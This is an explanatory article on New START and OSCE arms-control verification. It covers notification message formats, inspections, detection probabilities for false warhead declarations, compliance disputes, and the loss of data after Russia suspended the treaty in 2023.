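In the message number, RNC stands for the Russian centre (the American code is ANC), and SOA stands for strategic offensive arms, which marks the message as a New START one. It is the 212th message Russia sent under the treaty in 2014, and it uses Format 3. The reference is to the earlier message reporting that the missile had left its silo. The last line repeats the message number, so if that line is missing, the recipient knows that the transmission was cut off.

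The format has no field for the old total, but the recipient can work it out. If the base has two spare missiles after losing one, it must have had three before. If the American copy of the database showed four, either one side's records would be wrong or a message would be missing. The recipient can therefore use each message to check the earlier ones.

The sequence number gives a quicker warning. If message 0212 arrives right after 0210, Washington knows it missed 0211 and can ask for it. Without numbering, a lost notification would look the same as a day on which nothing happened. The numbering starts again each January, so losing the last message of December would leave no gap, and the recipient might not notice the error until the data exchange in March. The numbers also cannot reveal an event that the owner never reported.

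Fixed formats also make misunderstandings between two languages less likely. The headings never change, so translators can concentrate on the few words that do. Dates spell out the month because an American might read 12.03 as 3 December, while a Russian would read it as 12 March.

New START requires Greenwich Mean Time for a similar reason. Two governments using their own clocks could disagree about whether a report was late, or even about which day something happened. When a bomber lands in Russia's Far East at 2 a.m. on 5 June, it is 5 p.m. on 4 June in Greenwich and 1 p.m. in Washington. Some of the treaty's rules also count hours, such as the one on bomber visits of more than 24 hours.

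If part of a message is unclear, the annex requires the recipient to ask about it in Format 41, which identifies the message and lists the unclear fields. The sender must answer in Format 42, which can explain, correct or modify the original. The correction has its own number and refers to the original, so both sides' records show what changed. Format 43 is free text, for information that fits no other format. A government can also ask the treaty's commission to deal with a gap in the formats.

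A few notifications never went through the centres. When inspectors chose a base to visit, their team leader filled in a paper form with the site's name and coordinates. The leader and a member of the host's escort signed it and recorded the time in GMT.

### The network in Vienna

The Vienna Document of 1990, the OSCE states' agreement on military transparency, called for the OSCE Communications Network, which the Netherlands set up in 1992. According to the OSCE's *Communications Network*, it now connects about 150 terminals in almost all of the 57 OSCE states' capitals. Each terminal is a computer with a device that encrypts everything it exchanges with the servers in Vienna.

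The OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre runs the network, and a group of experts from the national delegations oversees it. Governments use one application for formal messages, another for the yearly data on their forces, and a third to search everything that states have sent since the network began. An analyst could use the third to follow a brigade through decades of yearly lists.

The OSCE's members pay for the network together, at least in part. *Permanent Council Decision No. 492*, for example, approved a supplementary budget to modernize it. The network's funding therefore depends on agreement among the members. All 57 states must approve the organisation's annual budget, which OSCE diplomats put at about 123 million euros for 2026. The Security and Human Rights Monitor reports that Russia, Armenia and Azerbaijan have all blocked the annual budget, mainly over election and human rights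 work or the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict. None of these disputes was about the network.

The network has mainly carried messages under CFE, the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The network also carries warnings about cyberattacks, a service states first used in 2020 to report the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in widely used software.

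For the yearly exchanges, governments have also delivered their lists on paper in Vienna. The US Mission to the OSCE counted 44 states that handed over Vienna Document data on paper in December 2008 and 45 that sent it electronically. The paper copies are useful because when a terminal sends nothing, other governments can't easily tell whether it is broken or its owner is withholding data. In 2008 Georgia blamed "technical delays" for its late CFE list, but then delivered it on paper.

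Since 2022 the interruptions have been deliberate. That January, Russia suspended inspections under the Vienna Document, officially because of the pandemic. After the invasion, Ukraine declared that it would no longer meet its reporting obligations, and other states stopped exchanging information with Russia over the network, according to SWP (2025), a German research institute. The rest of the system kept working, and the United States received 1,561 Vienna Document messages in 2022, a quarter more than the year before.

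### Two parties or fifty-seven

The American centre uses both channels, so its records show how differently they work. Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained these figures from its director:

| Agreement | Received in 2019 | Sent in 2019 | Received in 2022 | Sent in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (direct line) | 854 | 1,514 | 891 | 1,182 |
| CFE (OSCE network) | 974 | 50 | 844 | 55 |
| Vienna Document (OSCE network) | 1,885 | 33 | 1,561 | 36 |
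| Open Skies (OSCE network) | 915 | 89 | None | None |

On the direct line, both countries sent hundreds of messages a year about their own missiles and bombers, and the United States sent more than it received. On the network, the United States sent 55 CFE messages in 2022 and received 844, about 30 from each of the other states still taking part. The Open Skies figures end in 2020, when the United States left that treaty.

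A shared network is a much cheaper way to connect many governments than separate lines between them. Linking every pair of the 57 OSCE states would take 1,596 lines, while a hub in Vienna needs 57 connections. The United States had a smaller version of this problem when the Soviet Union broke up and START I went from two parties to five, because the American centre had to operate separate links to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. For two governments, a direct line is simple, since each buys and runs its own terminal and neither needs anyone else's approval to keep it going.

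The direct line protects secrets better than the OSCE network. Under the 1987 agreement, messages on the direct line are confidential unless both sides decide otherwise, and only two governments receive them. The OSCE network also uses encryption, but dozens of governments may read the same list, and any of them could leak it or pass it on. That risk is acceptable for the peacetime locations of tank brigades, but it would be harder to accept for the positions that START I required the parties to report after a mobile launcher changed bases.

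On a network, members can stop sending data to one country while still exchanging it with the rest. Britain and others did this to Russia with their CFE data in 2011, although an ally such as Belarus could still have passed the data on. On a two-party line, the exchange ends when either government stops sending.

Neither channel depends on a single treaty, which is probably why both have survived. The 1987 agreement has no end date, though either side can end it with 12 months' notice. Its parties can also add or remove kinds of messages. From 1994 to 2009, for example, the centres exchanged quarterly figures on strategic weapons under a separate understanding between Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin. The OSCE network still carries Vienna Document and cyber messages, although almost every party has left or suspended CFE.

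### What still flows in 2026

The most important messages the United States and Russia still send each other are launch notices under an agreement of 31 May 1988. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had refused to discuss such measures separately from a full arms treaty. But in May 1988, with START unfinished, the two governments took launch notices out of the negotiations and signed a separate agreement within weeks. The notices therefore did not lapse with START I or New START.

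A country planning to launch an ICBM or SLBM must tell the other at least 24 hours in advance. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates where the warheads will land. For a submarine launch, the launch area can be just the general area of sea. A notice remains valid for four days, so the country can wait out bad weather without sending another.

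The other side's warning crews can compare what they see with the date and the two areas in the notice, so they are less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

Both governments keep the notices confidential, so the evidence that they continue is indirect. Russia said in October 2023 that it was still sending them, and the State Department said in April 2025 that the agreement remained in force independently of New START. Neither country had accused the other of stopping, so Alberque and colleagues inferred in May 2026 that both had kept complying after New START expired. This inference is reasonable because the United States publicly accused Russia of violating New START when Russia stopped sending its other notifications in 2023.

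Russia also warned the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. The Oreshnik is usually described as an intermediate-range missile, so the 1988 agreement may not have required the warning. Russia apparently wanted to keep the United States from misreading the launch, even though the United States was arming Ukraine.

The 1989 agreement to give notice of major bomber exercises also remains in force. Many governments, including the American and Russian ones, have agreed to announce missile and space launches under the Hague Code of Conduct, which dates from 2002 and is voluntary. The American centre sent 114 notices under the code in 2022, more than twice as many as in 2017. In 2023 its director said the centre was still exchanging test messages with Moscow several times a day.

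More ambitious plans for sharing launch information failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would exchange data from their early-warning systems. They also agreed to notify each other before and after launches of many shorter-range missiles and all space rockets. Neither plan took effect, because the governments disagreed about missile defence and could not settle who would pay or be liable for accidents. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longer. The 1988 agreement has six short articles and gives each side only what it needs to recognise a test launch.

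## How could a false or missing notification be caught?

A government could compare the other side's notifications with its own satellite photographs, or send inspectors to the places listed in the notifications. According to the American commentary on START I's notification rules, which FAS republished, the notifications would help each side understand activities that its satellites detected and prepare inspections.

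According to the Congressional Research Service, satellites and other remote sensors supplied most of the information that the two countries needed. Each country could learn more from a satellite photograph by checking whether a notification matched it. For example, if an American satellite photographed a missile canister leaving a Russian base by rail and no notification arrived within the five days New START allowed, either Russia had broken the reporting rule or the canister was empty. The United States could then ask Russia which was true.

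### What a cheat would have to fake

A spare missile at an unlisted site violated New START even if Russia's totals were within the limits, so a single photograph could reveal the violation. Deployed mobile launchers did not have to stay at listed sites, so a photograph of one in a forest did not prove a violation by itself. Analysts would have had to count the launchers in the field and at the bases at about the same time and compare the total with the database.

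A government that wanted extra missiles therefore couldn't just leave out one message. Everything it reported afterwards would have to agree with the omission. Suppose Russia had secretly built ten mobile missiles, with launchers:

| Step | What Russia would have to hide | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The missiles leave the plant | The departure, which required 48 hours' notice and serial numbers | A photograph of a departure without a notice |
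| Russia stores them | The storage site, because inspectors could visit a listed one | A photograph of a missile at an unlisted site |
| The launchers join a base | Ten extra launchers whenever inspectors choose that base | Inspectors find more launchers than the host declared |
| The launchers stay in the field instead | Their repairs, supplies and crew changes | Satellites count more launchers than the database lists |

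According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, Russia could not keep the same mobile launchers away from base forever, because launchers need regular maintenance and every crew needs practice in the field. After a few inspections, the United States would also have a record of which missiles were away unusually often.

The committee was recommending the treaty, so it had a reason to stress how hard cheating would be. But it admitted that the United States would have difficulty determining with certainty how many deployed warheads or spare mobile missiles Russia had. In 1992, Robert Gates, then CIA director, had told the Senate much the same about START I.

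### Inside an inspection

New START gave each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and nuclear bombers. Eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots and test ranges. START I had allowed more inspections, but one Type One inspection covered what would have taken two under START I.

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a team of up to ten inspectors flew to an agreed airport and had four hours after landing to name the site. Within an hour of that deadline, the host had to freeze the site. Nothing large enough to hold a missile could leave, and crews had to stop opening silos and working on warheads. The host then had up to 24 hours to bring the team there. Without the freeze, it might have used that time to drive an extra launcher away or take warheads off a missile.

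The host also had to tell the team how many of the base's deployed weapons were present at the time. If fewer than 50 percent of the ICBMs, 30 percent of the SLBMs or 70 percent of the bombers were there, the team could choose another base or go home without using up an inspection. A host therefore couldn't waste the other side's inspections by emptying its bases.

When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host gave the team leader a written list of weapons and warheads, and the team leader picked one missile for the warhead count. The host could cover each warhead to hide its design, as long as inspectors could still count them. If the host said an object on the missile was not a nuclear warhead, inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

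The inspectors could also look inside one launcher that the host had declared empty. If it contained a missile, they could count that missile's warheads too and record the result. Both sides signed a report in English and Russian, in which the inspectors could note anything still unclear and the host could reply.

Inspectors could check notifications as well as the database. Suppose Russia reports that it has moved missile 5120 from a base to a storage depot. A Type Two team at the depot may read the serial number of every spare missile there. If 5120 is missing, the notification was wrong, and the missile might still be on a launcher that Russia has declared empty.

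| | Type One | Type Two |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit for each side | 10 | 8 |
| Where | Missile, submarine and bomber bases | Storage, loading, repair, training and elimination sites; test ranges; former declared facilities. At bases, only to check eliminated silos and converted submarine tubes |
| What inspectors could confirm | How many weapons of each type were there; the warheads on one missile | Spare missiles and their serial numbers; that the owner had really destroyed or converted a weapon; that a closed facility was not back in use |
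| What they could not confirm | Warheads on the other missiles; weapons on patrol | What was inside missile plants or at sites the host had never declared |

Inspectors could learn less about bombers. A team could check up to three of them for nuclear weapons, but neither country normally kept such weapons on board, so inspectors would expect to find none.

The treaty guaranteed inspectors a large sample of the missiles and mobile launchers that a state destroyed. Twice a year, the owner had to collect about a quarter of that year's destroyed solid-fuelled missiles at the elimination site and leave them for inspectors, so the other side could examine at least half of them in two inspections.

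By early 2019 the two countries had carried out 294 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* (2019). The treaty allowed at most 288 inspections in its first eight years, so both sides had used their full quota for those years and had begun using the ninth year's.

### Mistake or cheating?

The Senate committee also considered what an inspector's discovery would prove. A missile with the wrong serial number shows an error in the records, but it may be hard to tell whether the error was deliberate. Extra missiles or launchers at a base are stronger evidence of a violation.

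Whether a wrong warhead count suggests cheating depends on what else the owner has declared. The committee thought deceit would be a reasonable conclusion if inspectors found eight warheads on a missile and Russia had never declared more than six on that type. If Russia had declared six on some missiles of the type and eight on others, someone might have mixed up two missiles. The same mistake at several bases would be more suspicious, though still difficult to prove deliberate.

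Inspections could also show that a government had overestimated its rival. According to the U.S. Senate report, American inspectors who visited Russian bases under the earlier treaties found that some estimates of Soviet weapons production had been too high.

### Ten checks a year

Senator Christopher Bond, vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, argued in 2010 that the United States could not reliably verify New START's limit of 1,550 warheads. One of his reasons was that ten warhead inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force.

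That percentage matters much less than it seems to. Let *f* be the share of missiles with a false entry for warheads, and *n* the number of missiles that inspectors check at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of picking a missile with a true entry, so the probability that all the checks do is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

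$$\text{chance of detection} = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 5 percent of the entries are false, ten checks have a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of finding one. If 10 percent are false, the chance is about 65 percent. It grows as inspections continue:

| Share of false entries | 10 checks (one year) | 30 checks (three years) | 50 checks (five years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39% |
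| 5% | 40% | 79% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

The size of the force does not appear in the formula. The formula is exact only if inspectors might pick the same missile twice. If they check ten different missiles out of 400, of which 20 have false entries, the chance of finding at least one false entry rises only from 40.1 to 40.5 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* accused Bond of misunderstanding the statistics and rejected his implication that the other 98 percent of the force would be a mystery.

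If Russia put four undeclared warheads on each of 20 missiles, or 5 percent of a force of 400, it would have 80 more warheads than it reported, about 5 percent of the treaty limit. It would probably go undetected in the first year, but it would have about a four in five chance of being caught within three years. The Senate committee thought Russia would find these odds unattractive because the United States could respond by loading spare warheads onto its own missiles and bombers.

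The formula relies on several assumptions that may not hold:

- **Inspectors choose at random.** In practice they first chose a base and then a missile there. If Russia kept all its false entries at one base, the result would depend mostly on whether inspectors went there.
- **Every check is of a missile's warheads.** Visits to bomber bases used up the same ten inspections. With eight missile checks a year, the chance of detecting 5 percent of false entries falls from 40 to 34 percent.
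- **A check always exposes a false entry.** A badly designed cover could make warheads hard to count.
- **The entry is fixed before the inspectors choose.** Under New START, the host gave the team its list of warheads for each missile only after the team had named the base.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. A host with undeclared warheads at the chosen base could have given the inspectors the true, higher numbers. An increase since the last data exchange would not in itself have been a violation, because each side could lawfully add warheads between exchanges without reporting it. But the base's total would then have had to be higher at the next exchange, unless the host claimed to have removed the warheads. If this had happened at several bases, American officials would have had good reason to doubt Russia's totals for the bases they had not visited.

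Bond had a better argument about how New START counted warheads. Under START I, a missile carrying more warheads than the number set for its type was a violation, regardless of what the host had declared. New START let any missile carry any number, so inspectors could infer less about other missiles from one correct entry. The Senate committee accepted that this complicated verification, but thought the problem would be smaller if Russia loaded all missiles of a type the same way.

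The formula gives the chance of finding a false entry among the missiles that Russia declared, so it doesn't cover missiles left off the list. If Russia had hidden 50 missiles in an undeclared warehouse, inspectors could have checked every missile on the list without finding any of the hidden ones. Inspectors could visit only sites that Russia was declaring or had once declared, so the United States would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find the warehouse.

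### Counting tanks instead of warheads

CFE inspectors counted the tanks, guns and aircraft at a declared site and compared them with the host's figures for the units there. The more units and other sites a country declared, the more inspections it had to accept.

Inspectors had a harder time deciding whether a difference was a violation. If a brigade declared 50 tanks in December and had 46 in February, its government had not broken any rule, because the change was below 10 percent. The lists had no serial numbers, so inspectors could not have used them to tell whether the brigade had borrowed some of its tanks from a neighbouring unit for the day.

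CFE inspectors could also ask to look at an area where the other country had declared nothing. The country could refuse, although a refusal might arouse suspicion. New START had no equivalent to these requests.

### How the commissions handled disputes

When a photograph or inspection raised a question that messages between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could not settle, the question went to New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission. Either side could call a session and put any compliance question on the agenda. The commission could also agree on changes to the Protocol that did not affect the parties' basic rights and obligations. But its work was confidential, and because it had no judge, it could act only if both governments agreed.

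New START's commission was modeled on START I's, which produced 55 agreements and 40 joint statements in fifteen years. According to the Senate committee, disputes in the START I commission were about issues such as where weapons could be, how to destroy them and how inspections should work, rather than how many missiles each country had. The committee thought the usual motive for breaking the rules was to save money. Russia counted some weapons as eliminated without following the full procedure, although both sides knew the weapons no longer worked. The United States avoided the cost of eliminating old bombers by leaving them on its count while they rusted in Arizona.

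That summary may be too mild. The Washington Times (2010) reported complaints that Russia had failed to account for road-mobile missiles and had refused to let inspectors measure missile canisters. START I's serial numbers and factory monitors were supposed to keep mobile missiles from going unaccounted for.

Russia put covers over warheads during inspections, which made it hard for Americans to count the warheads, and the two sides worked through this problem. In February 2006 Russia demonstrated its covers for the SS-25 at the Vypolzovo missile base, and officials from both countries signed a report with the measurements. The Defense Department's text of the resulting document gives the outside diameter of one ring as 134 centimetres. New START's negotiators drew on this experience and required each side to demonstrate certain covers before first using them and to let the other side measure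 them.

Some discrepancies were just mistakes. Russia reported 906 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers as of 1 March 2014, and the State Department published a corrected figure of 905 on 1 July. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2014), a website run by analyst Pavel Podvig, notes similar mistakes happened under START I and suggests it can be hard to tell whether a bomber is operational.

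### The launchers that Russia wanted to count

The most serious dispute about the count before 2023 was over whether to include bombers and launch tubes that both countries knew about. To meet the 2018 limits, the United States had converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only non-nuclear weapons and disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, or 56 tubes. It then stopped counting them. In February 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the bombers and tubes could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. It also objected that the United States had not counted four training silos.

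These totaled 101 launchers and bombers. The United States was at the limit of 800 in 2021, so if Russia was right, the true total was about 900.

In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018), Podvig writes that, as he understood it, the US Navy converted submarine launch tubes by removing the gas generators that push a missile out and bolting the covers shut, and could reverse both steps. The United States argued that the treaty did not require a conversion to be permanent, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes. Russia relied on a rule that the other side must be able to "confirm the results of the conversion".

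Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point, but he became less sure when he found that the Protocol let a state use any one of several listed ways to convert a tube, including removing the gas generator. The treaty also favoured the United States on procedures it had devised itself. If Russia objected to one, the United States had to demonstrate it on request, but could then go ahead even if Russia was still dissatisfied.

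Podvig mostly agreed with the United States that the training silos were replicas and could not launch a missile. But START I had counted them as training launchers, so he thought the United States should show Russia why they no longer qualified. This would have been easy, since one of the bases had once offered public tours of its silo.

In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement, but they never issued one. Russia then took the dispute outside the commission. *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019) describes an unsigned letter in which Russian officials told American lawmakers that Russia had been unable to verify the submarine conversions since 2015. Russia was still accusing the United States of misleading data after the treaty's extension in 2021, according to Mccurdy's *Russia publishes nuclear arms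 numbers, accuses US of misleading data* (2021). In 2023 Russia cited the conversions as one of its reasons for suspending the treaty.

Inspectors could confirm that a tube had no gas generator and that its cover was bolted shut, but the governments disagreed about whether such a tube still counted, so more inspections would probably not have settled the dispute.

### Bombers with unfamiliar numbers

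A Russian military video of an exercise in October 2023 showed a Tu-95MS bomber with a red 68 on its nose gear door. In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), Podvig noted that this number was not on the known list of Russian bombers and confirmed that nobody had seen it during inspections. Another Tu-95MS, which Russia had shown to the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in September, appeared to be number 79, also unknown. Inspectors could probably have cleared up these discrepancies.

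Russia had used these painted numbers as the bombers' unique identifiers under New START, and a bomber normally kept its number for life. Podvig could not explain the change. It seems more likely that Russia repainted old aircraft than that it acquired extra ones, but a video isn't enough to tell which. Before the suspension, the United States could have compared the numbers with the database, asked Russia about them through the commission, and sent a team to read them at the bombers' base.

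## What was lost when the exchanges stopped?

The United States and Russia have twice gone without treaty data on each other's long-range nuclear forces. The first gap ran from START I's expiry in December 2009 until New START took effect in February 2011. The second began in February 2023, when Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and continues.

### Fourteen months without a treaty

When START I expired, notifications and inspections ended and the American monitors left Votkinsk. In 2010 Russia deployed the RS-24, a new missile with several warheads, and no treaty required it to report how many it had or where they were.

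The gap between START and New START is weak evidence of what the exchanges were worth. It was short, it followed fifteen years of detailed data, and from April 2010 the successor treaty was signed and awaiting approval. Neither government had much reason to build extra missiles that it would soon have to declare or hide.

Even the new data could not show exactly what had changed in the meantime. An analysis of the last START I figures counted about 608 Russian missiles and bombers that could carry warheads in July 2009. In February 2011 Russia declared 521 deployed. It had probably retired some of the other 87, but New START also had its own definition of "deployed", so outsiders could not tell how many. The two treaties' warhead totals were even harder to compare.

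### The State Department's yearly findings

The Senate required the State Department to report by 31 January each year on how New START had worked in the previous year. Inspections stopped almost three years before the data and notifications did, so these reports give some idea of what the United States could still judge without inspections, and then without any of the three.

| Year covered | Inspections in Russia | Data and notifications | American finding |
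|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None; both sides had paused them | Complete | Russia complied with the treaty |
| 2022 | None; Russia refused one in August | Complete | Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of the year |
| 2023 | None | None after 28 February | Russia probably did not exceed the warhead limit |
| 2024 | None | None | Russia made no large-scale breach but may have exceeded the warhead limit slightly at times |

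Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon arms control official, criticized the first finding in *Trust Without Verification* (2022), pointing out that the State Department had certified Russian compliance with no inspections to support it.

A year later, the State Department would not certify Russia's compliance. According to the Arms Control Association, it made two findings against Russia, for refusing inspections and for cancelling the commission meeting. It also could not determine that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the department did not consider any excess earlier in the year militarily significant.

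In 2022 the State Department had "less confidence in the accuracy of Russia's declarations" because inspectors were no longer checking them, according to a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quoted. Russia was still sending all its data and notifications that year, so missing messages can't explain the doubt. Inspectors had not checked the declarations in 2021 either, but by 2022 Russia had refused an inspection outright and its declared total had risen to 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

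Then the data stopped too. In mid-2023 the department still saw no significant activity above the limits, but it expected its confidence to "diminish over time", according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. For 2023 as a whole, it judged that Russia "likely did not exceed" the warhead limit but said it could not verify this, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* (2024).

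The *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 has the most uncertain wording. The State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above any treaty limit, but thought Russia had probably been close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have slightly exceeded it at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern but concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security.

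This doesn't necessarily mean that Russia added warheads in 2024. Its last declared total was one below the limit, so almost any uncertainty about the current total will include numbers above the limit. If the last total had been 1,474, as it was six months earlier, the same uncertainty might have led to a much milder finding. The department gave Russia's closeness to the limit as one of its reasons, along with the lack of verification.

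No report on 2025 seems to have become public, though it would have been due five days before the treaty expired. In May 2026, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still quoted the report on 2024. The duty to report lapsed with the treaty. So did the duties to warn the Senate of any sign that Russia planned to break out of the limits and to certify each year that American satellites and other sensors were good enough to monitor Russia, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*.

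### Why warheads became uncertain first

Silos, submarines and missile trucks are large enough for satellites to photograph. Warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, and the missile is usually inside a silo, submarine or canister. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists, therefore expected each government to become less sure over time about the other's deployed warheads in particular.

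By 2026 Russia had eight submarines of its newest class, each with 16 missiles that can carry up to six warheads apiece. Putting one more warhead on each missile would add 128 warheads, about 8 percent of the old treaty limit, and the submarines would look the same from above.

To estimate the current total, an American analyst has to start from the last declared one and adjust it for every group of missiles that has joined or left the force since. If a group has *n* missiles with *w* warheads on each:

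$$\text{current total} = \text{last declared total} + \sum_{\text{joined}} n \times w \; - \sum_{\text{left}} n \times w$$

Photographs often give a good value for *n*. The value of *w* has to come from the owner, from inspectors or from secret intelligence.

Suppose that after September 2022 one old submarine leaves the force and one new one joins it, each with 16 missiles. If the new missiles carry three to six warheads each, the new submarine adds 48 to 96 warheads. If the old missiles carried two to four each, removing the old submarine subtracts 32 to 64. Russia's total, which was 1,549, is now between 1,533 and 1,613, so an analyst who can see both submarines still can't tell whether Russia is within the limit.

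The actual uncertainty about the old submarine would be smaller, because Russia had declared the number of warheads at each submarine base. But the calculation also assumes that missiles already in service still carry the same number of warheads. If crews add warheads to those missiles, *n* doesn't change.

While the exchange was running, a range like this could last only until the next data update, when Russia had to give a new total. The State Department was referring to these totals when it said it now lacked a "baseline". After three years without a new total, the errors from each change have accumulated.

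The status of some launchers has also become less clear, at least to the public. Kristensen and colleagues count about 40 SS-18 missiles as still in service, in silos at Dombarovsky and Uzhur. Each can carry ten warheads, though they think Russia now loads fewer. Other analysts suspect that the silos are empty. The youngest SS-18s are more than 33 years old, Russia has not test-flown one for over a decade, and the factory that built them is in Ukraine. A satellite can photograph a closed silo but not the missile inside it. Under New START, Russia would have had to report each removal.

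### What inspections and notifications each supplied

The State Department's report on 2024 lists what it had lost, and the items came from different parts of the treaty:

| Source | Last available | What it gave the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | March 2020 | The host's warhead figure for each deployed missile at the base; a visual count on one of them |
| Six-monthly data exchange | 1 September 2022 | Total deployed warheads, with figures for ICBMs, for SLBMs and for each base |
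| Notifications | 28 February 2023 | Changes in a missile's location or status; which weapons Russia had destroyed or converted |

Only inspections let Americans compare a declared warhead number with the actual warheads. The department also thought the risk of being caught deterred Russia from making false declarations. This deterrent would have weakened from 2020, even though Russia kept sending declarations.

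Notifications never included warhead numbers and gave only indirect evidence of them. In a June 2023 fact sheet, the US State Department said that most notifications were mainly meant to help each side verify compliance, "especially in combination with on-site inspections".

Notifications did have a value of their own when Russia scrapped weapons. The State Department described them as a principal means of learning what Russia had destroyed or converted. In 2024 the United States removed six Minuteman III missiles and eight Trident II first stages from its force. The department published these numbers and the method used for each, but it could give no equivalent figures for Russia.

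The two governments also stopped exchanging recordings of missile test flights, which New START had allowed for up to five launches a year on each side.

The department said that inspections, data and notifications would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of Russian warheads in 2024, but would have been "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance. It did not say how much a full resumption would have narrowed its estimate. The details are in a classified annex.

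### Estimates without a total

Outside government, the people most affected were the analysts who estimate Russian forces from public sources. They never saw the base-by-base data, but they could use the published totals to estimate how many warheads each missile carried. Suppose Russia declares 540 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,549 warheads, and photographs and older data show that 150 of the 540 count as one warhead each. The other 390 missiles must then carry 1,399 warheads, an average of about 3.6 each.

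Without the declared total, the analyst has to guess the average load. If it could be anywhere from three to four warheads per missile, those 390 missiles carry between 1,170 and 1,560 warheads, and the whole force has between 1,320 and 1,710. The analyst had an exact total before and now has a range 390 warheads wide, though the force is the same.

The Federation of American Scientists' team publishes an estimate each year. *Russian nuclear weapons 2023* (2023) was the last one that could draw on recent treaty totals:

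| Estimated Russian warheads | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, deployed | 1,674 | 1,710 | 1,796 |
| Strategic, in storage | 999 | 1,112 | 810 |
| Shorter-range | 1,816 | 1,558 | 1,794 |
| Total stockpile | 4,489 | 4,380 | 4,400 |

These figures for deployed warheads are higher than New START's because the team includes about 200 bomber weapons stored at air bases, while the treaty counted one warhead per bomber.

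The estimate of Russia's deployed warheads has risen by 122, or 7 percent, since the data exchanges stopped. New missiles and submarines may account for much of the increase, but there is no longer a declared total to check the estimate against. In the 2026 estimate, ICBMs and SLBMs alone carry 1,596 warheads, above the treaty's limit of 1,550. Yet Kristensen and colleagues also think Russia appears to have stayed below the treaty's limits. Both could be true if, for example, some of the submarines they counted were in overhaul. Outsiders can no longer resolve a discrepancy of 50 or 100 warheads.

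Kristensen, Korda and colleagues have become less confident in their estimates of Russia's strategic forces. In *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024), they wrote that satellite images allowed a "relatively high-confidence estimate". In the same passage of the 2026 edition, they call it a "well-reasoned estimate" and warn that confidence will fall over time without treaty data.

The shorter-range weapons are a useful comparison because no treaty ever required Russia to exchange data about them. For several years the US government estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 of these warheads. In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, put the whole Russian arsenal at about 4,600 warheads, with 2,600 for strategic forces and "up to" 2,000 for shorter-range ones. This was the first such figure the US government had published in more than three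 decades. Kristensen and colleagues could match the strategic figure but had to raise their estimate of shorter-range warheads to come close to the total.

Strategic forces are also easier to analyze for other reasons, such as having large launchers with no other use, whereas most of Russia's shorter-range launchers can also fire conventional weapons. So missing data only partly explains the wider range.

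### Planning for the worst

A commander who knows only that the other side has between 1,320 and 1,710 deployed warheads will probably plan for 1,710, even if an exact count would show 1,549. General Kevin Chilton, then head of US Strategic Command, made this argument for New START in 2010. He told senators that without the treaty's data the United States would have to plan its forces around worst cases, which would cost more.

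According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published as the treaty expired, both countries had designed their modernisation programmes assuming the other would stay within New START's limits. Both also have many warheads in reserve. Russia could perhaps add 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and the United States could add about 400 to its ICBMs and realistically 400 to 500 to its submarines.

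The exchange would have given warning of some of these increases but not others. Loading bombers takes hours or days, so a bomber force could be ready long before the next data update. Adding warheads throughout the submarine force would take months, and throughout the ICBM force several years, so the totals for each base would have started to rise while most of the work was still ahead, giving the other government time to respond.

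It is harder to show that the missing data has led anyone to ask for more weapons. American officials have discussed a larger force. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended a range of options for expansion. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official at the National Security Council, said that the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years. A law passed in July 2025 included $62 million for work on reopening submarine launch tubes. But officials usually explain the need for a larger force by saying that China's arsenal is growing while Russia's remains large. The exchange did not cover Chinese forces, so the lost data is at most one cause among several.

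Estimates of unmonitored forces seem to be too high. In 2020 Strategic Command predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, but Kristensen and colleagues found that it had not happened by 2026. They warn that most public numbers on Russian weapons come from the American military, which tends to favour high estimates when it assesses threats. For strategic forces, the totals exchanged twice a year under the treaty once corrected such estimates.

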